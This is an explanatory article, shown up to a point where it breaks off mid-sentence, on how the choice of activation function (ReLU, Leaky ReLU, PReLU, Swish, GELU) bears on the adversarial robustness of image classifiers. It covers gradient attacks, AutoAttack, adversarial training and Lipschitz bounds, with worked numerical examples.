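# Leaky ReLU, PReLU, Swish and GELU as activation functions for adversarial robustness

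## Adversarial attacks and adversarial training

An activation function is the nonlinear function that a neural network applies in each of its units. Most image networks use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Leaky ReLU, parametric ReLU (PReLU), Swish and GELU are alternatives that still respond to negative numbers. Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to keep classifying correctly when someone changes the input slightly to cause a mistake. The changed input is called an adversarial example, and the change can be too small for a person to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each pixel of a photograph by about one brightness level, which caused the image classifier GoogLeNet to give it a different label.

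The choice of activation function could affect adversarial robustness because attacks and defences both use gradients, which are backpropagated through the network's activation functions.

### A layer and its two gradients

A layer is a set of units. Each unit takes the numbers h₁, h₂, … from the layer before (in the first layer, the pixels), multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products together with a constant b:

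x = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

This sum x is the pre-activation. The unit outputs f(x), where f is the activation function. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. A loss function L, nearly always cross-entropy for image classifiers, computes a single number from the logits and the correct label. This number is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

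A gradient lists how much the loss would change if each of a set of numbers moved a little. Backpropagation computes it from the last layer backwards with the chain rule. Write g for the derivative of the loss with respect to one unit's output. Two derivatives follow for that unit:

- with respect to the weight wᵢ: g · f′(x) · hᵢ
- with respect to the incoming number hᵢ: g · f′(x) · wᵢ

Training computes the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the derivatives with respect to the input pixels to change the pixels so that the loss increases. The slope of the activation function, f′(x), is a factor in both sets of derivatives. A ReLU unit with a negative pre-activation has zero slope, so it contributes nothing to either, while a Leaky ReLU unit with the same pre-activation contributes a little.

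### FGSM and PGD

An attacker without limits could replace the image with a different one, so every robustness claim comes with a perturbation budget ε, which usually caps the change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of eight brightness levels. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set ε to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and to 4/255 for ImageNet, whose images are larger. They also assume that the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights. They note that resistance to such changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in any broader sense.

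The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. Let u be the image, y its correct label and θ the weights. The attack takes one step:

u′ = u + ε · sign(∇ᵤ L(θ, u, y))

Suppose two pixels have brightness levels 128 and 100, and raising each by one level changes the loss by +0.008 and −0.001 respectively. With a budget of eight levels, FGSM follows the signs of these changes and moves the pixels to 136 and 92. The second pixel has an eighth of the first one's influence but moves just as far, because the budget applies to each pixel separately. If the loss were linear, it would rise by 8 × (0.008 + 0.001) = 0.072. Two pixels contribute little, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, and their small contributions add up. Goodfellow and colleagues considered this accumulation the main reason adversarial examples exist. They saw ReLU, among other designs, as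 part of the problem, because engineers chose it for the near-linear behaviour that makes networks easy to train, and one-step attacks exploit that same behaviour.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. It starts from a random point u₀ within the budget and repeats

uₜ₊₁ = Π(uₜ + α · sign(∇ᵤ L(θ, uₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, clips every pixel back into the range from u − ε to u + ε (and into the range of valid pixel values). Take the same two pixels, with α at two levels and a random start at 133 and 93. The first step leads to 135 and 91. But 91 lies nine levels below the original 100, so the projection returns it to 92. Now suppose that at this new point the sign for the second pixel has flipped. The next step leads to 137, clipped to 136, and to 94. FGSM would have left that pixel at 92 on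 the strength of a gradient that no longer applied.

The number in names like PGD-7 and PGD-20 is the number of attack steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. This was a useful guide in practice, but PGD can still fail badly with a poor step size or an unsuitable loss.

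### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is, strictly, the share it classifies correctly under every change the budget allows. Nobody can compute this for a network of useful size, and Croce and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard even for a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly. This gives only an upper bound, because a better attack might have caused more errors, so a robust accuracy means very little unless the attack is named. For one CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, Mądry and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 87.3% and robust accuracies of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

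Weak attacks can inflate robustness figures, but gradient masking is a more serious problem. It makes the network's gradients uninformative, so gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a defence can cause this by making the computation non-differentiable or numerically unstable, by randomising the network or its input, or by chaining so many computations that gradients explode or vanish. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed that the problem was common by circumventing seven of the nine defences it examined from a single conference. An activation function changes the gradients directly, so masking is always a possible explanation when a new one appears to improve robustness.

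AutoAttack is the field's answer to both problems. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network assigns the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero in computer arithmetic. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant has this effect without changing a single decision, and PGD then has no direction to follow. Their ensemble consists of four attacks:

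- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that starts with a large step, halves it when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
- APGD on the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, which divides the gap between logits by another gap between logits, so that rescaling has no effect. It aims in turn at each of the nine most plausible wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, again with chosen wrong classes as targets.
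- Square Attack, a random search of up to 5,000 queries that sees only the network's output scores and uses no gradient at all.

An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. The settings never change from one network to the next, so nobody can flatter a defence by tuning the attack badly, and figures from different papers become comparable. On 49 published networks, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in every case but one, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. (For one network APGD on cross-entropy left 89.48% standing, and APGD on the other loss left nothing.)

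Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it should still be treated as one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names a network that scores 75.28% under AutoAttack as the most robust on CIFAR-10. The public leaderboard RobustBench also records a stronger attack that lowers the score to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the network that this one modifies.

### Training against the attack

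The lowest entry on the same leaderboard is a network with ordinary training, which has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. An activation function that raised this robust accuracy by a few points would be of little use, so the main question is what an activation function adds to adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns.

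Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training down as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average over (u, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, u + δ, y) ]

with δ ranging over all changes within the budget. One training step goes as follows. The inner problem holds the weights fixed and runs an attack, typically PGD, which uses the gradient with respect to the image to produce u + δ. The outer problem then holds u + δ fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and updates them. With PGD-7 that makes seven gradient computations for the example and one for the weights, roughly eight times the work of ordinary training. The activation function's slope enters all eight. A different activation can thus change which adversarial examples the network trains on, what it learns from them, or both, and a final accuracy figure does not separate the two effects.

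Danskin's theorem guarantees that following the weight gradient at the worst-case example improves the whole min-max objective, but it requires a continuously differentiable function. ReLU doesn't meet this condition because it has a kink at zero, and PGD finds the worst-case example only approximately. Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training, so the kink does not prevent adversarial training from working. Their result does not show whether training would work better without the kink.

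Earlier versions of adversarial training used FGSM for the inner problem. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the loss on clean images with the loss on their FGSM counterparts, and the error rate on FGSM examples of handwritten digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9% at a budget of 0.25. TRADES, a widely used later variant from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), keeps the ordinary loss on clean images and adds a penalty that pushes the decision boundary away from the data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes this penalty as the KL divergence between the network's predicted probabilities for the clean and the perturbed image.

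Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Across 96 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, Bunzel found clean accuracy on average 7.59 points below that of an ordinarily trained network of the same or a closely related architecture. Robust accuracy has improved in large steps, through several kinds of change. RobustBench lists the network of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% under AutoAttack and a TRADES network of the same architecture at 53.08%, at a slightly smaller perturbation budget. The 73.71% network is far larger and was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), counts activation functions among the components that strongly influence the outcome, but an effect of one or two points is hard to detect among differences of this size unless everything else stays fixed.

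### Two kinds of overfitting

Ordinary image networks can train for a very long time without getting worse on new images, but adversarially trained networks are prone to robust overfitting. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) showed that after a certain point, further training keeps lowering the loss on adversarial versions of the training images while raising it on adversarial versions of test images. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) trained a ReLU network on CIFAR-10 against PGD-10 at 8/255. It finished with a robust accuracy of 82.46% on training images and 49.25% on test images, the latter under PGD-20. An earlier checkpoint had reached 51.06% on the test images. Stopping early recovers the lost robust accuracy but sacrifices some clean accuracy, which was still rising, from 81.62% at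 the early checkpoint to 83.73% at the end.

Weight decay is the usual remedy for ordinary overfitting. It adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the loss, so each update also moves every weight slightly towards zero. Small weights offer some protection because an attacker with budget ε can shift a linear classifier's score by at most ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …). However, Goodfellow and colleagues observed that the penalty continues to shrink the weights after the classifier has a comfortable margin, when the effect of adversarial training would diminish. On handwritten digits, a penalty on absolute weights with a coefficient of only 0.0025 in the first layer left the network stuck at over 5% error on its own training set. Singla and colleagues, describing earlier experiments, report that weight penalties help somewhat against robust overfitting but do no better than early stopping.

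Catastrophic overfitting is far more abrupt and occurs in training against single-step attacks. *Fast is better than free* (2020) coined the term for runs in which accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), FGSM training without early stopping ended at 0.00% accuracy on adversarial examples, compared with 50.48% for PGD-10 training. FGSM extrapolates the gradient at the clean image across the entire perturbation budget. If the loss curves along that step, the step no longer ends where the loss is high, and the network can learn to handle that one point while remaining vulnerable elsewhere in the permitted region. Starting FGSM from a random point helps, which the same paper attributes to a shorter average perturbation, over which a linear approximation is more accurate. However, a random start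 is not enough at larger budgets. At 16/255, FGSM training with a random start reached 22.24% accuracy under a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10 training.

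## How ReLU, Leaky ReLU, PReLU, Swish and GELU differ

All five functions have a slope f′(x) at or very near 1 for large positive pre-activations, so their effects on gradients differ mainly around and below zero.

In the formulas, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and φ(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at x.

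| Function | Output f(x) | First derivative f′(x) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | x if x > 0, otherwise 0 | 1 if x > 0, 0 if x < 0 |
| Leaky ReLU | x if x > 0, otherwise kx (k fixed) | 1 if x > 0, k if x < 0 |
| PReLU | x if x > 0, otherwise kx (k learned) | 1 if x > 0, k if x < 0 |
| Swish | x · σ(βx) | σ(βx) + βx · σ(βx) · (1 − σ(βx)) |
| GELU | x · Φ(x) | Φ(x) + x · φ(x) |

SiLU is Swish with β = 1. The derivatives of ReLU, Leaky ReLU and PReLU jump at zero, so software assigns them a value there. Swish and GELU have first derivatives that are continuous everywhere, which is what *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) means by "smooth".

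The inventors of these functions wanted easier training or higher accuracy on ordinary data, not robustness to attacks. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) make the same point in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* about the earlier activations with adjustable parameters, including PReLU.

### Units that stop learning

A ReLU unit is normally inactive on many training examples and learns nothing from them. In *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models*, Maas, Hannun and Ng (2013) found that the average ReLU unit in the last hidden layer of a four-hidden-layer speech-recognition network was active on only 11% of inputs. But if a unit's pre-activation is negative on every training example, all its weight gradients are zero and training cannot adjust the unit directly. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) defines a dead unit as one that becomes inactive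 on the whole training set and stays that way.

Take a unit with a single incoming number h = 2, a weight of 0.5 and a constant of −3. Its pre-activation is −2. Suppose the loss would fall if the unit's output rose, with g = −1. The derivative for the weight is g · f′(x) · h:

- ReLU: −1 × 0 × 2 = 0, so the weight stays at 0.5.
- Leaky ReLU with k = 0.01: −1 × 0.01 × 2 = −0.02. If training moves the weight by a tenth of the derivative, it rises to 0.502.
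- PReLU with k = 0.25: −1 × 0.25 × 2 = −0.5, and the weight rises to 0.55.

The unit with a negative slope moves back towards positive pre-activations, although at k = 0.01 it moves very slowly.

Maas and colleagues introduced Leaky ReLU, with k = 0.01, to remove the risk that inactive units never recover. On recorded telephone conversations, their four-layer networks got 23.7% of words wrong with Leaky ReLU and 23.6% with ReLU, though the leaky networks trained slightly faster. One likely reason for the small difference is that many inactive ReLU units recover anyway. Earlier layers keep learning through other units, which changes the inactive unit's inputs and can push its pre-activation above zero. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) notes that inactive ReLU units are common at individual training steps but rarely stay inactive throughout training.

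Most current networks have more than four layers, and depth makes the problem worse. *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die* (Douglas and Yu, 2018) found that in CIFAR-10 networks, units in layers without skip connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it) were generally active less than half the time, and even less often nearer the output. *TeLU Activation Function for Fast and Stable Deep Learning* (Fernandez and Mali, 2024) cites earlier work in which inactivity became more likely with depth and less likely with width.

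*The Resurrection of the ReLU* (2025) describes a more direct test. After 40 training passes through CIFAR-100, many ReLU units in layers 12 and 13 of VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, never fired. When the experimenters kept ReLU's output but used the derivative of a smooth function during backpropagation, units in those two layers fired moderately often. Using Leaky ReLU's derivative instead gave consistently poor accuracy, so a non-zero slope alone was not enough to produce the gain. These networks were trained on clean images, and results could well differ under adversarial training.

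PReLU learns the slope k for negative inputs during training. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* to improve accuracy on ImageNet. The derivative of the unit's output with respect to k is x when the pre-activation x is negative and zero otherwise, so only negative pre-activations train the slope. They started every slope at 0.25 and did not apply weight decay to the slopes, which would have pulled them towards zero, the slope ReLU uses for negative inputs.

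In a 14-layer network, ReLU had an error rate of 33.82%. A fixed slope of 0.25 barely changed the error (33.80%), while one learned slope per layer lowered it to 32.71% with only 13 extra parameters, so the benefit came from fitting the slope to each layer. The learned slopes ranged from 0.681 in the first layer to 0.008 in a later one. He et al. attribute the high first-layer slope to that layer's filters, which mostly detect edges and textures, where a strong negative response is as informative as a positive one.

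### The linear path in Leaky ReLU

Leaky ReLU is a weighted sum of its own input and ReLU:

LeakyReLU(x) = kx + (1 − k) · ReLU(x)

Leaky ReLU can be written as kx + (1 − k)ReLU(x), which equals x for positive x and kx for negative x. A Leaky ReLU layer therefore behaves like a ReLU layer with a linear layer beside it, both using the same weights. The linear part has a share of 1% at k = 0.01 and 25% at k = 0.25. At k = 1 the layer is entirely linear, and a stack of such layers reduces to one linear function. PReLU has the same form, but k is learned.

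The slopes k of the linear parts multiply across layers. In a network with ten activation layers, the path from pixels to logits that uses only the linear parts is scaled by k¹⁰, which is 10⁻²⁰ for k = 0.01 and about 10⁻⁶ for k = 0.25. This path is therefore negligible at the usual settings. The leak has more effect on gradients that pass through only one or two inactive units, which would block them if k were zero.

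A larger k could either help or harm robustness. It lets more of the gradient through, which could help adversarial training find damaging perturbations and adjust more weights in response. But it also makes every unit more linear, and Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to near-linear behaviour. The kink at zero also remains, where the slope jumps by 1 − k. That jump is 0.99 for k = 0.01 and 0.75 for k = 0.25, compared with 1 for ReLU.

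### Where Swish and GELU come from

GELU began as an average over random decisions. Dropout, a common guard against overfitting, sets randomly chosen unit outputs to zero during training. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, made the random choice depend on the pre-activation: a unit keeps x with probability Φ(x) and otherwise outputs zero. A strongly negative x is almost always dropped and a strongly positive one almost always kept. The average output is

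Φ(x) · x + (1 − Φ(x)) · 0 = x · Φ(x)

and this average is GELU, which involves no randomness. On CIFAR-100 it had an error rate of 20.74%, compared with 21.77% for ReLU. Hendrycks and Gimpel also added uniform random noise to handwritten digits and found that the GELU network coped at least as well as the ReLU one. That is a much easier test than an adversarial attack, because random noise doesn't follow the gradient towards a higher loss.

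*Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017) proposed SiLU for programs that learn games from rewards. In a simplified but harder version of Tetris, networks with one hidden layer scored 214 on average with SiLU and 191 with ReLU. In deeper networks, the scores were 217 and 215, not a significant difference.

Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) found Swish through an automated search, described in *Searching for Activation Functions*. Their program combined simple operations into candidate functions, trained a small CIFAR-10 network with each one and ranked the candidates by validation accuracy. They then tested the leading candidates in larger networks and chose x · σ(βx). Its ImageNet accuracy was higher than ReLU's by 0.9 percentage points in one network and 0.6 in another. The sharpness β can be fixed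 or learned. At β = 0 the function is the straight line x/2, and as β grows it approaches ReLU. Hendrycks and Gimpel approximate GELU by x · σ(1.702x), which is Swish with β = 1.702.

### The dip below zero

The following values show how far the functions differ at moderate pre-activations. Each cell gives the output first and the derivative second.

| Function | x = −3 | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 |
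|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / undefined | 1 / 1 |
| Leaky ReLU, k = 0.01 | −0.030 / 0.010 | −0.010 / 0.010 | 0 / undefined | 1 / 1 |
| PReLU, k = 0.25 | −0.750 / 0.250 | −0.250 / 0.250 | 0 / undefined | 1 / 1 |
| SiLU | −0.142 / −0.088 | −0.269 / 0.072 | 0 / 0.500 | 0.731 / 0.928 |
| GELU | −0.004 / −0.012 | −0.159 / −0.083 | 0 / 0.500 | 0.841 / 1.083 |

SiLU and GELU multiply x by a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as x falls. As x drops below zero, the output first falls, because x grows in magnitude faster than the factor shrinks. Further out, the factor shrinks faster and the output rises back towards zero. The minimum is about −0.28 at x = −1.28 for SiLU and about −0.17 at x = −0.75 for GELU. The slope is negative to the left of the minimum and positive to the right, so at x = −1 GELU's derivative is negative and SiLU's is positive.

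A negative slope reverses the direction of an update. In the earlier example, the unit has a pre-activation of −2 and its output needs to rise. SiLU has a slope of −0.091 there, so the derivative for the weight is −1 × (−0.091) × 2 = +0.18, and the training step lowers the weight from 0.5 to 0.482. The pre-activation falls to about −2.04, which raises the output slightly but moves the unit further from the positive side, whereas Leaky ReLU would have moved it closer. The same reversal can affect an attack. If a large FGSM step carries a unit across the minimum, the rest of the step changes that unit's output in the opposite direction to the direction indicated by the gradient.

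These cases are common. Ramachandran and colleagues found that a large percentage of the pre-activations in a trained 32-layer Swish network fell between −5 and 0. Elfwing and colleagues considered the minimum useful because the slope is zero there, which makes it act as a soft floor that discourages large weights.

Leaky ReLU and PReLU keep a constant gradient however far the pre-activation falls below zero, whereas the gradients of SiLU and GELU fade towards zero. *The Resurrection of the ReLU* groups Leaky ReLU with GELU and SiLU as functions with non-zero gradients for negative pre-activations, a common simplification that leaves out this difference. SiLU's slope is −0.088 at −3, −0.027 at −5 and −0.0004 at −10. GELU's fades much sooner and is only −0.000007 at −5. The slope becomes smaller in size than the 0.01 of an ordinary Leaky ReLU below about −3.1 for GELU and −6.3 for SiLU. A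 GELU unit whose pre-activation is around −5 on every training image is in practice as stuck as a ReLU unit whose pre-activation is always negative. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* counts very small gradients, as well as zero ones, among the obstacles to recovery.

### Maximum slope and sensitivity

ReLU's slope never exceeds 1, and neither does Leaky ReLU's as long as k lies between 0 and 1. (A PReLU unit that learned a slope above 1 would have that slope as its maximum, but He and colleagues rarely saw one.) Swish and GELU do exceed 1, and the dip is the reason. Both satisfy f(x) − f(−x) = x, from which it follows that

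f′(x) + f′(−x) = 1

Wherever Swish or GELU has a negative slope on the left, its slope at the mirror-image point on the right exceeds 1 by the same amount. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) lists the minimum and maximum slopes as −0.0998 and 1.0998 for SiLU and −0.1289 and 1.1289 for GELU. *Aggregation Buffer* (2025) sets the second derivative to zero to derive where these occur, which is at about ±2.4 for SiLU and ±√2 for GELU. Changing β moves these points toward or away from zero and alters how sharply Swish bends, but the maximum slope stays at 1.0998.

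The maximum slope matters for guarantees. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference between two inputs, and for an activation function it equals the largest absolute slope. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the rule for chained functions: the constant of the chain is at most the product of the individual constants. For a network with weight matrices W₁, W₂, … and an activation with maximum slope s between each pair, this gives

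size of the change in the logits ≤ ‖W₁‖ · s · ‖W₂‖ · s · … × size of the change in the image

where ‖W‖ is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector, and both sizes are ordinary Euclidean lengths. If the top logit leads the others by more than any change the bound permits, no attack of that size can alter the prediction.

With ten activation layers, the factors of the maximum slope s multiply to 1 for ReLU and Leaky ReLU, 2.59 for SiLU and 3.36 for GELU. Given identical weights, the largest perturbation that the bound can prove harmless is therefore 3.36 times smaller for GELU than for ReLU. Small errors in s also compound across layers. *CertViT* (2023), a method for certifying image transformers, reads GELU's maximum slope off a graph as 1.12, slightly below the true value, so a bound that uses this figure is slightly too low to be a strict guarantee.

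GELU's larger bound does not make a GELU network more fragile in practice. The bound assumes the maximum slope at every unit in every layer, which for GELU would require every pre-activation to equal √2. GELU's slope is less than 1 for pre-activations below about 0.75, whereas an active ReLU unit always has a slope of exactly 1. Training also produces different weights for different activations, and the resulting differences in weight norms can easily outweigh a factor of three in the bound. The bound does not depend on Leaky ReLU's negative slope k either, so with the same weights it is identical for k = 0, k = 0.01 and k = 0.5.

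## Whether the activation protects a normally trained network

Some researchers expect certain activations to make a network harder to fool even without adversarial training. Fernandez and Mali describe piecewise linear functions such as ReLU, Leaky ReLU and PReLU as susceptible to adversarial noise and suggest smooth functions for secure applications. They argue that a small change to the input can switch off units the network depends on, or switch on units that took no part in training. Whether another activation would prevent this depends on how far an attacker can move a unit's pre-activation and how much of that movement the activation passes on.

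### How small changes add up

As with the score of a linear classifier, the most that an attacker with budget ε can shift the pre-activation of a first-layer unit with n inputs is

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

where m is the mean absolute weight. Goodfellow and colleagues built their linear explanation of adversarial examples on this sum. The budget ε stays the same however many inputs there are, but the shift grows in proportion to n.

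With 1,000 inputs, a mean absolute weight of 0.05 and ε = 0.03 (slightly less than 8/255), an adversarial perturbation can shift a pre-activation by 0.03 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 1.5, enough to move it from −1 to 0.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same size, changes with random signs typically shift the pre-activation by only about 0.05. Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with two kinds of random noise, and FGSM at a budget of 0.25 still caused error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as without noise.

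The sum of the absolute weights also determines how much the inputs must change to reverse a decision. For a linear classifier that decides by the sign of its score, the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) calculates this change by dividing the size of the score by that sum. If the score is −1 and the absolute weights sum to 50, moving every input by 0.02 in the direction that raises the score brings it to zero, and moving them any further changes the class.

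Adversarial examples don't require a nonlinear activation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which has no hidden units, to tell the digit 3 from the digit 7, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25. Whether linearity also explains adversarial examples in deep networks is less certain. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the logits of one deep network followed visibly straight segments as they increased ε. They also tested a linear classifier on adversarial examples made for this network. When both models got an example wrong, both chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

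*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity more directly. A network built from piecewise linear parts is linear within each of many small regions of its input space. If the network were linear around an image, the image and its FGSM counterpart would share a region. In the experiments they lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption. The result does rule out exact linearity, but the adding-up argument holds as long as most slopes keep their sign within the perturbation budget, and a count of boundaries doesn't show how much the slopes change at each one.

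*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) summarises a competing explanation, that networks rely on features that predict the label well but that small changes to the input can destroy. If this is right, some of the vulnerability comes from the data, and a new activation would probably not remove that part.

### How much of the shift each activation passes on

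The following table shows how much a unit's output changes when an attack raises its pre-activation by 1.5, from three different starting points.

| Function | −3 to −1.5 | −1 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Leaky ReLU, k = 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| PReLU, k = 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| SiLU | −0.13 | 0.58 | 1.45 |
| GELU | −0.10 | 0.50 | 1.61 |

All five functions pass on at least part of the change when the pre-activation crosses zero. Only ReLU blocks it completely when the unit stays inactive, while SiLU and GELU let a little through. When the pre-activation moves between 0.5 and 2, GELU passes on slightly more than the full shift because its slope can exceed 1. These differences are small compared with the shift, and every unit in the next layer again sums many changed inputs.

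If the input to a ReLU-type unit with slope k for negative inputs moves from −1 to 0.5, the output changes by 0.5 + k, so any positive k makes the change larger than ReLU's 0.5. If linearity makes networks vulnerable, Leaky ReLU and PReLU should therefore be slightly less robust than ReLU. At the usual k = 0.01 the change is 0.51, so any effect should be tiny. But like the Lipschitz bound, this comparison assumes identical weights.

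Units that are much more nonlinear do behave differently. A radial basis function (RBF) unit responds strongly to inputs near one point and hardly at all to others. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a shallow RBF network on handwritten digits with FGSM at a budget of 0.25. The network got 55.4% of the examples wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test images. When they tried to train deep networks with similar units, every model nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error rate on its training set.

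### Early defences based on the activation alone

Several later proposals tried to get some of the RBF network's resistance from units that are easier to train. Zhao and Griffin (2016), in *Suppressing the Unusual*, used symmetric activations, whose output peaks at zero and falls on both sides. One was the bell curve exp(−x²), and the other was a triangle that rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. They reasoned that clean images produce pre-activations in a compact range, so a unit that outputs little or nothing outside this range would suppress the unusual signals that adversarial examples cause.

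The attack took a single step along the sign of the gradient, towards a wrong class. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.03, it raised the error rate from 21.7% to 88.5% in the ordinary network and from 22.6% to 38.8% in the best symmetric one. However, the networks differed in more than their activations. The symmetric network also trained on noisy images, used a different loss function and had an extra layer at the end. The ordinary network had only one ReLU layer and no activation after its convolutional layers, so it was more linear than a typical ReLU network.

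Zhao and Griffin attributed the gain to the small slopes of their activations away from zero. They argued that when the gradient is small, an attacker needs a large perturbation to change the output. This holds only if the gradient stays small across the whole perturbation budget. The triangular function has zero slope at x = −1.2, but the shift of 1.5 from the earlier example would take the pre-activation to 0.3 and the output from 0 to 0.7. A one-step attack would get no gradient information from this unit, even though the unit's output is easy to change. Because of such gradient masking, a one-step attack can fail even when the network isn't robust.

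Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, kept ReLU but capped its output at a value t, set to 1 in their experiments. The cap was meant to stop a perturbation from growing as it passes through the layers. In the table above, it would reduce the change in output from 1.50 to 0.50 for a unit whose input goes from 0.5 to 2, but it would not affect one whose input goes from −1 to 0.5. They also derived a bound on how much the network's output can change, and this bound depends on t and not on the weights. But it covers any two images, including images of different classes, and doesn't get tighter for smaller perturbations, so it can't show that a small perturbation leaves the label unchanged.

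In Zantedeschi and colleagues' experiments, the effect of the cap depended on the architecture. Under FGSM on handwritten digits at a budget of 0.1, it raised the robust accuracy of a plain convolutional network from 73.88% to 87.74% but lowered that of a network with a skip connection from 61.88% to 58.51%. Their full defence combined the cap with training on images with Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, they tested this defence with five attacks prepared against a different, undefended network. Noise training gave higher accuracy with ordinary ReLU than with the capped version against all five, so the cap did not help there. Their accuracy figures for attacks aimed directly at the defended network come from variants of FGSM, which is a weak test.

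In *SPLASH*, Tavakoli, Agostinelli and Baldi (2020) made the activation's shape learnable. A SPLASH unit is a piecewise linear function with learned slopes and seven fixed kinks, at 0, ±1, ±2 and ±2.5. It starts as ReLU. During training it came to resemble Leaky ReLU, then became roughly symmetric, with positive outputs for negative inputs. Tavakoli and colleagues pointed to this symmetry, and to Zhao and Griffin's argument, as a possible reason for its robustness.

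Their experiments also compare Swish directly with ReLU in normally trained networks. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in four ways:

- The one-pixel attack searches for a single pixel whose change causes a mistake, using only the network's output scores.
- The boundary attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original.
- FGSM takes its usual single step.
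- The Carlini–Wagner attack uses gradients to look for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that causes a mistake.

For ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, the average numbers of successful attacks were as follows.

| Attack | ReLU | Swish | SPLASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 689 | 650 | 493 |
| Boundary | 790 | 793 | 621 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.04 | 736 | 730 | 617 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 903 | 911 | 870 |

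Swish had a small advantage over ReLU under FGSM, the weakest gradient attack, which succeeded less often against Swish in 11 of 12 comparisons across four architectures and three budgets, by up to 56 images. It had no consistent advantage under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the strongest, where it did better in two architectures and worse in the other two, by at most 13 images. SPLASH beat ReLU in every comparison, but under the Carlini–Wagner attack its lead shrank to between 24 and 34 images, and the attack still succeeded on at least 863 of the 1,000 images. Because that attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, the average size of the change would have been more informative than the number of successes.

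### Varying one feature of the activation at a time

These early defences often changed the training as well as the activation, or several features of the activation at once. Dai and colleagues isolated the effect of shape more carefully. They took six adjustable activations, all of which match or approach ReLU at some setting:

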